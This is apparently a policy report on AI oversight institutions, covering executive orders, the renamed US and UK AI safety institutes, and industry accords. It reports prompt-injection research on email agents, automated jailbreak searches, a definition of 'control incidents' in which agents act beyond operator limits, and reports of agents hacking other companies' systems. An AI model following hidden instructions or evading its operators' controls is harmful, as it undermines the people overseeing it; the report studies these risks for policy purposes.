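In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Critics blamed collusion among power companies, regulators and politicians, and the prime minister, Naoto Kan, called for the regulator to leave the ministry. In August the government announced that it would merge the regulator with an advisory commission and attach the new body to the Environment Ministry. The new body, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, opened in September 2012. In 2024 it formally rejected a reactor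 restart for the first time, at Tsuruga, because there might be an active fault beneath the reactor.

Supporters of separation hope for refusals like that, but the move to another ministry may not have caused this one. The authority was also working under new rules, and the country had just seen the damage a nuclear accident could do. A regulator still inside the trade ministry might have become stricter after 2011 too.

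### How far separation helps

The AEC, the Minerals Management Service and the Japanese regulator attract attention because something went wrong, or seemed about to. After a disaster, investigators look for a cause, and a conflict between an agency's duties is easy to find and understand. Few people investigate an agency with two mandates that has done its job quietly for forty years. Anyone who studies only the failures will find dual mandates in many of them, but can't tell how often dual mandates lead to failure.

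The comparison should also include regulators with no promotional duty, such as the NRC, which oversaw Three Mile Island when a reactor there melted. The detailed cases concern real harm, but they are a biased selection because they center on disasters. Carrigan's study avoids much of this bias by including nearly all federal agencies, whether or not they had a disaster. But its measure of performance is only loosely related to accidents, so it tells us little about safety.

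The evidence gives moderate support to keeping promotion and regulation apart. Agencies that do both perform worse on average, and they seem to do worst when they must help and restrain the same companies, as the AEC had to. Separation removes that conflict, and for nuclear power it probably loses little coordination. But the Minerals Management Service suggests that political pressure can reach a regulator however Congress organizes it, and the 737 MAX shows that a regulator without enough engineers will depend on the industry's engineers. The Convention's requirement for adequate staff and money may matter as much as its better-known rule on separation.

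Reforms are also hard to judge because governments usually split an agency just after a disaster. Major accidents are rare, so the next ten years would probably look better even if nobody had changed anything. A better test would be an agency split in a quiet period for reasons unrelated to safety. The AEC is closer to this than the other cases, since no disaster prompted Congress to split it and the main aim was to pool energy research. The Three Mile Island accident still happened within five years of the split.

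## What did the rescission of Executive Order 14110 remove, and what replaced it?

Congress set the AEC's duties by statute, but American policy on frontier AI rests mostly on executive orders, which a new president can revoke without Congress. President Biden signed the most important of them, Executive Order 14110, on October 30, 2023. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

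### What Biden's order required

The order's subjects ranged from civil rights to attracting foreign engineers, but its toughest safety provision applied to developers of the largest models. In the official text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a broadly capable model that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. The company had to report its training plans, how it protected the model's weights (the numbers that determine what a model does, which a thief could copy), and the results of its red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm.

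Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Probably no model on the market in October 2023 had passed that threshold, so Biden was setting it for the next generation of models. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report any large computing cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at full speed, such a cluster would reach the general model threshold in about eleven and a half days.

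The duty to report rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and makes wilful refusal a crime. But companies only had to report, so a developer with alarming test results could have sent them to Commerce and released the model the next day without breaking the order, whereas a utility could not run a reactor until the AEC had licensed it.

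Biden also gave NIST 270 days to write guidance on managing the risks of generative AI, secure software development and red-team testing. Companies didn't have to follow the guidance, but their reports had to cover tests based on it. The White House budget office wrote two memoranda in 2024 with detailed rules for the government's own use of AI. Agencies had to test and monitor any system that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it. They also had to follow new rules when they bought AI.

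### What ended and what survived

Trump revoked the order in Executive Order 14148, where it was the 59th item on a list of his predecessor's orders (section 2(ggg), as cited in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). How much this removed depended on how much of the order each agency had already carried out.

The reporting duty was the least finished part of the order. Commerce had surveyed some developers in early 2024, and in September it proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. The rule was not final when Trump revoked the order, and it never took effect. A proposal to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models was also unfinished. The government therefore lost a regular source of information just before the reports would have begun.

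NIST had already done much of its work under the order. In July 2024 it published guidance on generative AI and on secure software. Both documents were voluntary, so revoking the order did not cancel them. Its guidance on preventing the misuse of the most capable models was still a draft in January 2025.

The rules for government agencies survived best. Trump gave the budget office 60 days to revise the two memoranda, and the replacements came out in April 2025. They put more weight on adopting AI quickly and dropped the separate categories for systems that affected rights and systems that affected safety. But they kept the chief AI officers, the public inventories of systems, and testing before use for AI now classed as "high-impact".

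### A different statement of purpose

Biden began the order by saying that AI had "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". The first of his eight principles was that AI "must be safe and secure", and the second was to promote "responsible innovation, competition, and collaboration". The order therefore directed the federal government both to advance AI and to guard against its dangers, but it spread these jobs over many agencies instead of giving both to one.

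Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on January 23, 2025. Its stated policy was to preserve and extend the country's "global AI dominance" for the sake of national security, a competitive economy and human flourishing (Federal Register, 2025). The text contains neither "safety" nor "risk". The order directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, but not to assess which measures had made people safer. Where a measure might be an obstacle to the new policy, officials were to suspend, revise or rescind it if the law allowed.

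The order also called for an action plan within 180 days. The administration published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, with more than 90 recommended measures for removing regulation, building data centres and power supplies, and selling American AI abroad. The plan kept testing as a way to protect the country from attack, recommending that the US institute, which had just lost "safety" from its name, evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It also recommended that the government fund research on how to understand and control AI systems. Biden's concerns about discrimination and misinformation largely disappeared.

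The administration then turned to state AI laws. Its allies in Congress had proposed a ten-year moratorium on them, and Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported that 260 state lawmakers, from both parties and all 50 states, opposed it. The Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill in July 2025. In December, Trump tried to achieve some of the same effect by executive order. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told Commerce to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them.

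An executive order can't override a state law, which takes a court or Congress, but its threat of lawsuits and lost money can still discourage legislatures. Without federal rules, states such as California were writing the only binding American safety requirements for frontier developers. The December order tried to stop states from regulating, so it is better evidence of promotional drift than the January 2025 rescission, which cancelled a reporting rule that was not yet in force.

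### A testing framework that nobody can read

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security holes in software. Officials who had opposed oversight became alarmed, and on June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes its main provision, a voluntary arrangement in which developers submit models for evaluation. If a model's hacking ability passes a classified threshold, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

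An earlier version allowed 90 days for review. Trump had been due to sign the order in May but put it off, and according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), he said he was worried that it would make American companies lose their lead over China. This is unusually direct evidence of motive, because the president gave the wish to advance the technology as his reason for delaying a safety measure. The review period was then cut to 30 days. A good team can still learn a great deal about a model in that time, but it has less time to find anything unexpected. The final text also rules out reading the order as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing".

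The framework was due by August 1. The White House said it had met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). As of September 10, the White House had still not published the framework, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

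The Treasury, the National Security Agency (the government's electronic intelligence service) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency are in charge. NIST has only a consulting role in designing the framework, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense, because publishing them would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. It is harder to see why the terms of companies' participation should also be secret. Without those terms, nobody outside the government and the companies can tell whether a developer has kept to the arrangement or whether the government acted on what it found.

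### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length. Each company promised to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack into systems
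- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the whole arrangement.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

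The companies' own staff and directors check compliance, along with auditors the companies choose. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Auditors paid by the company they examine can do useful work, as financial auditors do, but financial auditors follow common standards, and a regulator inspects them and can punish them. Under the accord, the companies will meet to agree on standards among themselves.

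The promises did become more specific on December 3, when officials met the signatories and they set dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by the January date to review compliance. Missing a date carries no penalty, although it would embarrass a company in front of the White House and its competitors.

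The accord is broader than the June order because it covers biological and chemical threats and models that behave in unintended ways, as well as hacking. It is also the only 2026 measure whose text allows for binding rules. The signatories agreed that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) names the force's four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, who runs research at the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

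The Force does not check whether companies comply with anything. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the Force has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the government should do, including how it should handle reports of AI-related hacks and other incidents. Counting from the announcement, the report is due around February 1, 2027, and the Force had not published it by early December. Ferguson's own agency, the Federal Trade Commission, can act against companies that deceive the public, which might in principle include a company that falsely claimed to follow the accord, but the Force does not share that power.

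Its instructions come close to a dual mandate. Trump told the Force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI, and the same four officials must judge how much oversight it needs. Clayton has described AI as both an opportunity and a threat, but he told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high".

The Justice Department also combines promotion and oversight, on a smaller scale. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a group, announced on November 5, that will coordinate prosecutions of people who misuse AI and absorb the department's earlier AI task force. It will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Prosecutors can use ordinary law against someone who commits fraud with a model, but the group has no new power over how developers test their models.

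### Did the old order hold anyone back?

The administration argues that American companies lead because the government leaves them alone. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, credits the industry's growth to "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of the Biden years. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the US institute's new name in 2025, he said that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards".

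Taken literally, Lutnick's claim is wrong, because the institute's standards were voluntary. Defenders of Biden's order can add that its main compulsory rule on developers never took effect, and that it would have applied only to the few companies that could afford training runs large enough to be covered, which were mostly running the tests anyway. Executive Order 14179 does not name any model or company that Biden's order had delayed.

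A better argument for the rescission is that an investor could reasonably have expected the reporting duty to grow into a licensing requirement. Biden had told officials to take steps towards making safety guidelines mandatory for operators of critical infrastructure, and he had used a law meant for national defence to demand information from software companies. Computing power is also only a rough guide to danger, since a smaller model with better training methods can overtake a larger one, so a fixed threshold would have caught some harmless models and missed some dangerous ones. These objections are more persuasive as reasons for a narrower order or a better threshold than for having no reporting at all, particularly after Mythos, when the administration itself wanted to know what new models could do.

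Trump's framework asks for more than Biden did in one respect, because it gives government testers the model itself before its wider release, while Biden wanted companies to report their own test results. The administration would answer that companies can refuse, though a company that sells to the government may not feel free to. According to Mondaq, the June order sets no criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access, though the government helps choose them. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* that this could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had sued. A published rule for every developer above a threshold would have been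 more burdensome on paper, but it would have given officials less room to treat companies differently.

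## What changed when the US AI Safety Institute was renamed?

Under both presidents, the government has also had its own testers, in the small NIST office that began as the AI Safety Institute. The office has had three names, and officials gave it a list of tasks under each. Comparing those lists with what its staff then did shows how far its purpose has changed.

### The first institute

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute in London on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI. Its stated goals in 2024 were to advance the science of AI safety, develop and spread safe practices, and support other institutions working on safety. CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role* credits Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, with agreements that let it test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release.

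None of these goals was promotional, but when Kelly left in February 2025, she wrote that the institute's mission "remains vital to the future of AI innovation". She may have chosen those words with the new administration in mind, since Trump had just revoked Biden's order and his plans for the institute were unclear.

The institute had begun to focus on a narrower set of dangers before Trump returned to office. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, describes the workshop that NIST held in November 2023 to start the institute's work. Oduro, who works on policy at the research group Data & Society, asked the organisers to cover bias and discrimination in every working group. They didn't, and the one group planned on society and technology became a group on safety and security. Civil society groups had reason to be disappointed, but this was not a shift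 towards promoting AI, because testers who look only at hacking and biological weapons can still be strict about both.

### How "safety" left the name

On May 27, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told an awards ceremony that people needed a place to go with the question "Is this a safe model?", but that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Two days later, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration was about to adopt a name that kept the word "safety". One of its sources had seen an early draft of the press release, which left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. On June 3, Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

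Lutnick did not explain why "safety" was dropped from the institute's name. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and promised that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" in commercial AI. Having both jobs gives CAISI's staff some reason to want the products they evaluate to pass.

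The statement gave CAISI six tasks, which its current page still lists. The table compares them with the 2024 goals and with a list of focus areas from slides that NIST (2026) prepared in March for its outside advisory committee. The labels are rough, and some tasks could fit two.

| Name and date | Stated task | Type |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Advance the science of AI safety | Testing |
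| AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Develop and spread safe practices | Standards |
| AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Support other institutions working on safety | Testing and standards |
| CAISI, June 2025, and CAISSI now | Write security guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards | Standards |
| CAISI, June 2025, and CAISSI now | Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate risks to national security | Testing |
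| CAISI, June 2025, and CAISSI now | Assess American and rival systems, the adoption of foreign ones, and the state of competition | Testing |
| CAISI, June 2025, and CAISSI now | Look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Security |
| CAISI, June 2025, and CAISSI now | Develop tests and carry them out with other federal agencies | Testing |
| CAISI, June 2025, and CAISSI now | Guard against burdensome foreign regulation and ensure US dominance of international standards | Promotion |
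| CAISI, March 2026 | Support the diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the US economy | Promotion |
| CAISI, March 2026 | Shape the international environment to support the adoption of American AI | Promotion |
| CAISI, March 2026 | Track competition between the US and China | Security |
| CAISI, March 2026 | Support the secure deployment of American AI | Security |
| CAISI, March 2026 | Protect American AI from adversaries | Security |

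Promotion first appears in the June 2025 statement, as the last of six tasks. In the March 2026 list, the first two of five tasks are about promotion. The March list also adds the aim of spreading AI through the American economy, whereas the 2025 statement mentioned adoption only when it called for measuring the adoption of foreign systems.

The March list is weaker evidence than a formal statement of duties. Officials wrote it for a presentation that they matched to the administration's AI Action Plan, which names NIST in more than 25 measures. The five focus areas omit testing, but later slides describe it at length. When the office took its present name, NIST kept the June 2025 tasks almost word for word and did not add domestic adoption. The most likely reading is that adoption became a priority for managers without becoming an official duty.

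Even the 2025 list gives the office a dual mandate. It is supposed to test American models for dangers, and also to argue against strict foreign rules on those models when it thinks the rules are unnecessary. These duties can conflict. If the office published a finding that an American model gives amateurs real help with a biological weapon, a foreign government could cite the report to justify a strict rule on American models.

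Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that works on AI policy, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", as MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He pointed to the work on security vulnerabilities and model evaluation, and the table supports him on both.

Oduro objected to the change in whom the office serves. The original institute was supposed to advance its science with academics and civil society as well as companies, whereas Lutnick made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact" in the government. She accepted that an office in the Commerce Department had always been under pressure to favor industry.

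Her view gained support in 2026, when the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organisations that share research with the institute, became the NIST AI Consortium. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) says that it will concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. Its work includes promoting AI technology developed in the United States. It has more than 290 member organisations and NIST has invited others to join, so critics can still join, but the consortium now has a different aim.

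### From "AI" to "super intelligence"

The second renaming had little to do with the office itself. In September 2026, Trump "rechristened" artificial intelligence as super intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, and told federal agencies to use the new term. By September 30, NIST had retitled its general page on AI, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*. The National Science Foundation made the same change on its page, *Super Intelligence*.

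The main reason seems to be that the president prefers the term "super intelligence". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gives a more substantial reason in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*. He argues that artificial intelligence covers everything from chess engines to spam filters, while super intelligence refers to persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several ways. His team renamed its own AI programme on that basis in November.

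Hammond's distinction would justify using "SI" for some systems and "AI" for the rest, but federal agencies have instead replaced "AI" with "SI". NIST's retitled page still covers the whole field and links to an "AI Risk Management Framework". Only readers who know about the order would realise that "commercial SI systems" in CAISSI's task list means the same products as "commercial AI systems" did a few months earlier.

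The new name, Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, puts innovation ahead of standards, whereas simply replacing "AI" with "SI" in the old name would have produced Center for SI Standards and Innovation. The new order looks promotional, but we can't infer much from it, since the tasks stayed the same and whoever chose the name may only have wanted an abbreviation one letter away from the old one.

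### What the testers kept doing

The institute has carried out more than 40 evaluations. Its first two agreements with developers were with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it later reached others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

According to NIST, such an agreement gives testers privileged access to a model before and after its release. The company waives its terms of service, which normally forbid users to break a model's safeguards, so that the testers can try to do so. Both sides share results in confidence, and the company can use them to improve the safeguards. The waiver suggests that the office still works on safety.

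Some of the research also continued through the first renaming. An AI agent that handles someone's email may follow instructions hidden in a message as though its user had written them. To study this, the institute's staff built a replica of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files. They published their first experiments in January 2025, under the institute's old name.

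By March 2026 they had a system that searches for attacks automatically, keeps and varies the ones that work, and measures how much effort it takes to break each model. They found that standard security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model resists an attacker who adapts, and that Chinese models were more vulnerable than the leading American ones.

CAISI also led a task force on national security testing, with members from the departments of Energy, War and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The slides call CAISI the government's "central hub" for model testing. Trump's June 2026 order weakened that claim by putting other agencies in charge of the hacking tests.

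As of July, according to Transformer, the office still had a head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment at OpenAI. But the public could see less of its work with companies after May, when the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. The agreements probably survived, since Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* still listed all three companies in July among those whose models the centre examined.

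Transformer also points out that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. Either CAISI found less or the companies kept its findings confidential, as the agreements allow.

### Tests that help to sell AI

Alongside its security work, CAISI took on projects to get more people to use AI. In spring 2026 it was preparing online discussions with the White House science office about what holds back adoption in healthcare, finance and education. These were meant to produce a plan for evaluation projects that would "lower barriers". CAISI also agreed to help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI systems at the point of purchase.

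A good test can serve both adoption and safety. If a hospital learns from a reliable evaluation that a model misreads one scan in twenty, it can refuse to buy the model or use it only with a doctor's check. NIST has long done this kind of work for other industries, and buyers trust its measurements because it has no stake in the result. A stake in adoption could change which tests the renamed institute chooses to run, even if staff report every result honestly, because a team that must find ways to lower barriers will look for uses where AI does well.

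Adoption work also takes up the time of a small staff. The task lists don't include the number of people who have moved to it from testing, which would show whether adoption has displaced safety work.

Some planned work serves both security and promotion. CAISI was preparing guidelines to help developers prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one. Such guidelines protect American companies' sales and make it harder for a hostile government to copy a dangerous capability.

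### Leaders and money

Kelly left in February 2025. In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and the White House had him removed four days later. His replacement, Chris Fall, had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, reported on July 21 that Fall had resigned after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason.

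NIST director Arvind Raman, an engineer and former dean at Purdue University, has also been the office's acting director since then. The administration had still not named a permanent director as of November 8, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

Little in this sequence points to promotion of AI. Fall came from government science and Raman from a university, not from an AI company or an industry lobby. But an acting director who runs a whole institute has less time to argue with the White House about one small office within it, and Burns's case shows how quickly the post can go to someone else.

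AP's budget figure is lower than Transformer's because it leaves out the two-year loan. The office can't plan permanent posts around that loan, so AP's $10 million a year is the better guide to the office's size.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the office more money and support, which doesn't fit a simple account of companies depriving their overseer of resources. Developers may prefer the office to state regulation, because they can refuse its voluntary testing but must comply with state laws.

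### What the public can read

In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its model assessments in June. AP's claim in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad.

On October 16 CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a paper on how to prepare for incidents in the training and testing of AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains the paper's central idea, the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator set. A control incident differs from an ordinary cyberattack because the computer system causes the harm instead of being its target.

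The definition of a control incident covers only uninstructed actions. If an agent told to fix a program opens an unauthorised connection to an outside company, that is a control incident, unless an attacker hid the instruction to do so in a file, in which case the agencies count the action as instructed. The agencies advise developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their controls. They also advise developers to have ways to shut an agent down quickly, use independent outside auditors, and start a training run only when their leaders are satisfied with a structured risk assessment.

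This voluntary advice is AI safety work under another name, on a subject that Lutnick's statement did not mention. He had told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". In June 2025, many officials thought the risk of agents escaping their operators' control was speculative. By October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported agents that hacked into other companies' systems, which made the risk demonstrable.

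On November 24 the office asked for comments by February 22 on a second document, NIST's draft guide *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is how much more people can do with a model's help than without it. Evaluators use it to judge, for example, whether a chatbot makes an amateur more dangerous than a search engine would.

The office is therefore publishing methods again, if it ever stopped. That doesn't mean it has resumed publishing findings about particular companies, though CAISI's page does feature an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai released the model on June 16, so CAISI finished the assessment at about the time of the halt or after it. The order to stop may have come later in the month, or it may not have covered Chinese models.

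Most of the assessments that NIST has publicised under the newer names are of Chinese models. The March slides mention two reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and NIST later announced an evaluation of its V4 Pro model. The AI Action Plan told officials to evaluate Chinese frontier models for signs of Communist Party censorship and publish the results. In late 2024, by contrast, the old institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

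Buyers should know about a model's weaknesses, but if the government publishes those of foreign models and keeps those of American ones confidential, American products will look safer whether or not they are, even if every report on a Chinese model is accurate. Of all the changes since 2025, this difference in disclosure comes closest to promotion through the safety work itself. It arises partly because American companies give the testers access on confidential terms, while anyone can download an open Chinese model and publish what they find.

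### A tester in the department for growth

Transformer notes that the Commerce Department's mission, to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities", could conflict with the institute's priority of safety. Some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving the office to the Department of Energy, War or State.

The conflict between promoting AI and overseeing it is real, but it can't explain what changed in 2025, because the institute was part of the Commerce Department from the beginning. Under Biden, the department had both a duty to promote growth and a clear instruction to work on safety. Lutnick replaced that instruction but kept the institute in Commerce. Its location matters mainly because nobody above it in the department has safety as a first duty, which leaves it poorly protected.

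Decisions about particular models have bypassed CAISI and, to some extent, the Commerce Department. When the administration placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and Fall was briefed on its capabilities. According to Transformer, the decision resulted from a contest for influence among people close to the president, including former AI adviser David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISI also had only a marginal role in the decisions to delay and then approve GPT-5.6.

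### Closer to the White House

Two former government officials told AP that officials at the office were asked in autumn 2026 to report informally to a part of the White House. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the office. Public evidence of the arrangement is therefore thin, and its terms are unknown.

Some people think it could help the office by giving it more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of the summer make this a serious argument. The office could not affect decisions that Wiles and Bessent were making, because nobody had to listen to it. A report that reaches the White House directly has a chance of being read before a model's release. The president's staff can also pressure a company in ways that a NIST scientist can't.

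Critics told AP they fear that officials could alter or mute the office's findings in deference to the tech industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, sees a wider pattern in which the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. He argues that this leaves less attention for consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

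If CAISSI could publish its assessments, reporting to the president's staff would add influence with little downside, because officials who ignored a warning would risk having to explain themselves. Without publication, the only readers are people who also want America to lead in AI, and they can drop an inconvenient result without anyone outside the White House noticing. With the assessments halted, reporting without publication is the more likely arrangement for now.

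## Did the UK institute's new name change its work?

The UK removed "safety" from its institute's name nearly four months before the US did, but the British institute still publishes findings about American models. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at a security conference in Munich on February 14, 2025, a few days after the Paris AI summit. He said the institute's work would not change, but the instructions he gave it that month did change the work in a few ways.

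### What Kyle added and dropped

The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said the team's work would include looking for ways to stop people using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, including models that anyone can download.

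The department also said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. One of them ran a scheme to support new ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems. In a written statement the same day, Kyle said that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

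Kyle's description was not quite right, though it fit the institute's past work better than its founders' plans. When the government introduced the institute in November 2023, it listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects the institute's evaluations would investigate. But the institute's published model tests had concentrated on hacking, dangerous chemistry and biology, and how easily users could get round a model's safeguards.

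The new name meant less than some readers thought. Kyle's speech covered chemical and biological weapons as well as cyber threats, and he said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI "could undermine human control". He called losing control of advanced AI catastrophic. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* nevertheless called the change a significant shift and reported that the institute would now be dedicated to countering cyber threats.

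Kyle also reassured the companies that testing was "not a barrier to market access". This was already true, since the institute had never been able to keep a model off the market.

### The agreement with Anthropic

In the same press release, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services and speed up scientific research. It promised similar deals with other companies to help the economy grow.

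The government's Sovereign AI unit arranged the deal, so the testers did not have to promote anything. But the same department ran both groups, and the same minister answered for both. The department wanted Anthropic as a partner while it was also testing the company's models. A minister in that position has some reason to prefer that embarrassing results stay private.

The AI Security Institute has no promotional task of its own, whereas the American office must argue against burdensome foreign rules. But the institute opens its research agenda by calling AI "an enormous opportunity to the UK", and says the country must deal with security risks to build public trust and ensure safe adoption. Growth is therefore part of the reason for the safety work. That is harmless as long as good tests increase trust, but it gives the institute a motive to hesitate when an honest result would reduce trust.

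The institute moved closer to the officials who promote AI in July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished its parent department. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, along with responsibility for AI strategy and public sector adoption of AI. A new AI taskforce at the centre of government would "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that the Cabinet Office also helps run a £500 million fund that invests in British AI firms. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, works across both departments that run the fund.

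Suppose the Cabinet Office wants to put a chatbot in every benefits office, and the institute finds that strangers can trick the chatbot into revealing claimants' details. Under the new arrangement, Narayan could stop the project faster than a minister in another department could, but he could also more easily ask the testers to keep quiet.

### Money and research

Estimates put the institute's funding at about six to eight times that of its American counterpart, which implies a budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. According to Transformer, it also has more than three times the staff. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* called the institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

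Burnham's government has since promised more money. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* puts the new money in the latest Budget at £500 million, but this also has to pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so the institute's share could be small. Still, the government clearly hasn't underfunded testing in favour of promotion.

The institute's research also fits Kyle's claim that the work would go on. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced £27 million in grants, some of it from partner organisations, for 60 projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. An office that had turned to ordinary cybercrime would have little reason to fund this. Even the research on wider social effects continued, with the institute publishing a large study in *Science* of how well chatbots persuade people.

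A letter that the institute's leaders sent to Burnham on November 29, 2026 is the clearest sign that the institute is still concerned with loss of control. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, and it came out the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). According to a summary in the business magazine Inc. Russia, the leaders argue that companies increasingly use AI to build the next generation of AI, which could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027. If models write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other models to check the work, and any errors those models miss could affect later ones. The leaders had no reliable evidence that existing safeguards would control much stronger systems.

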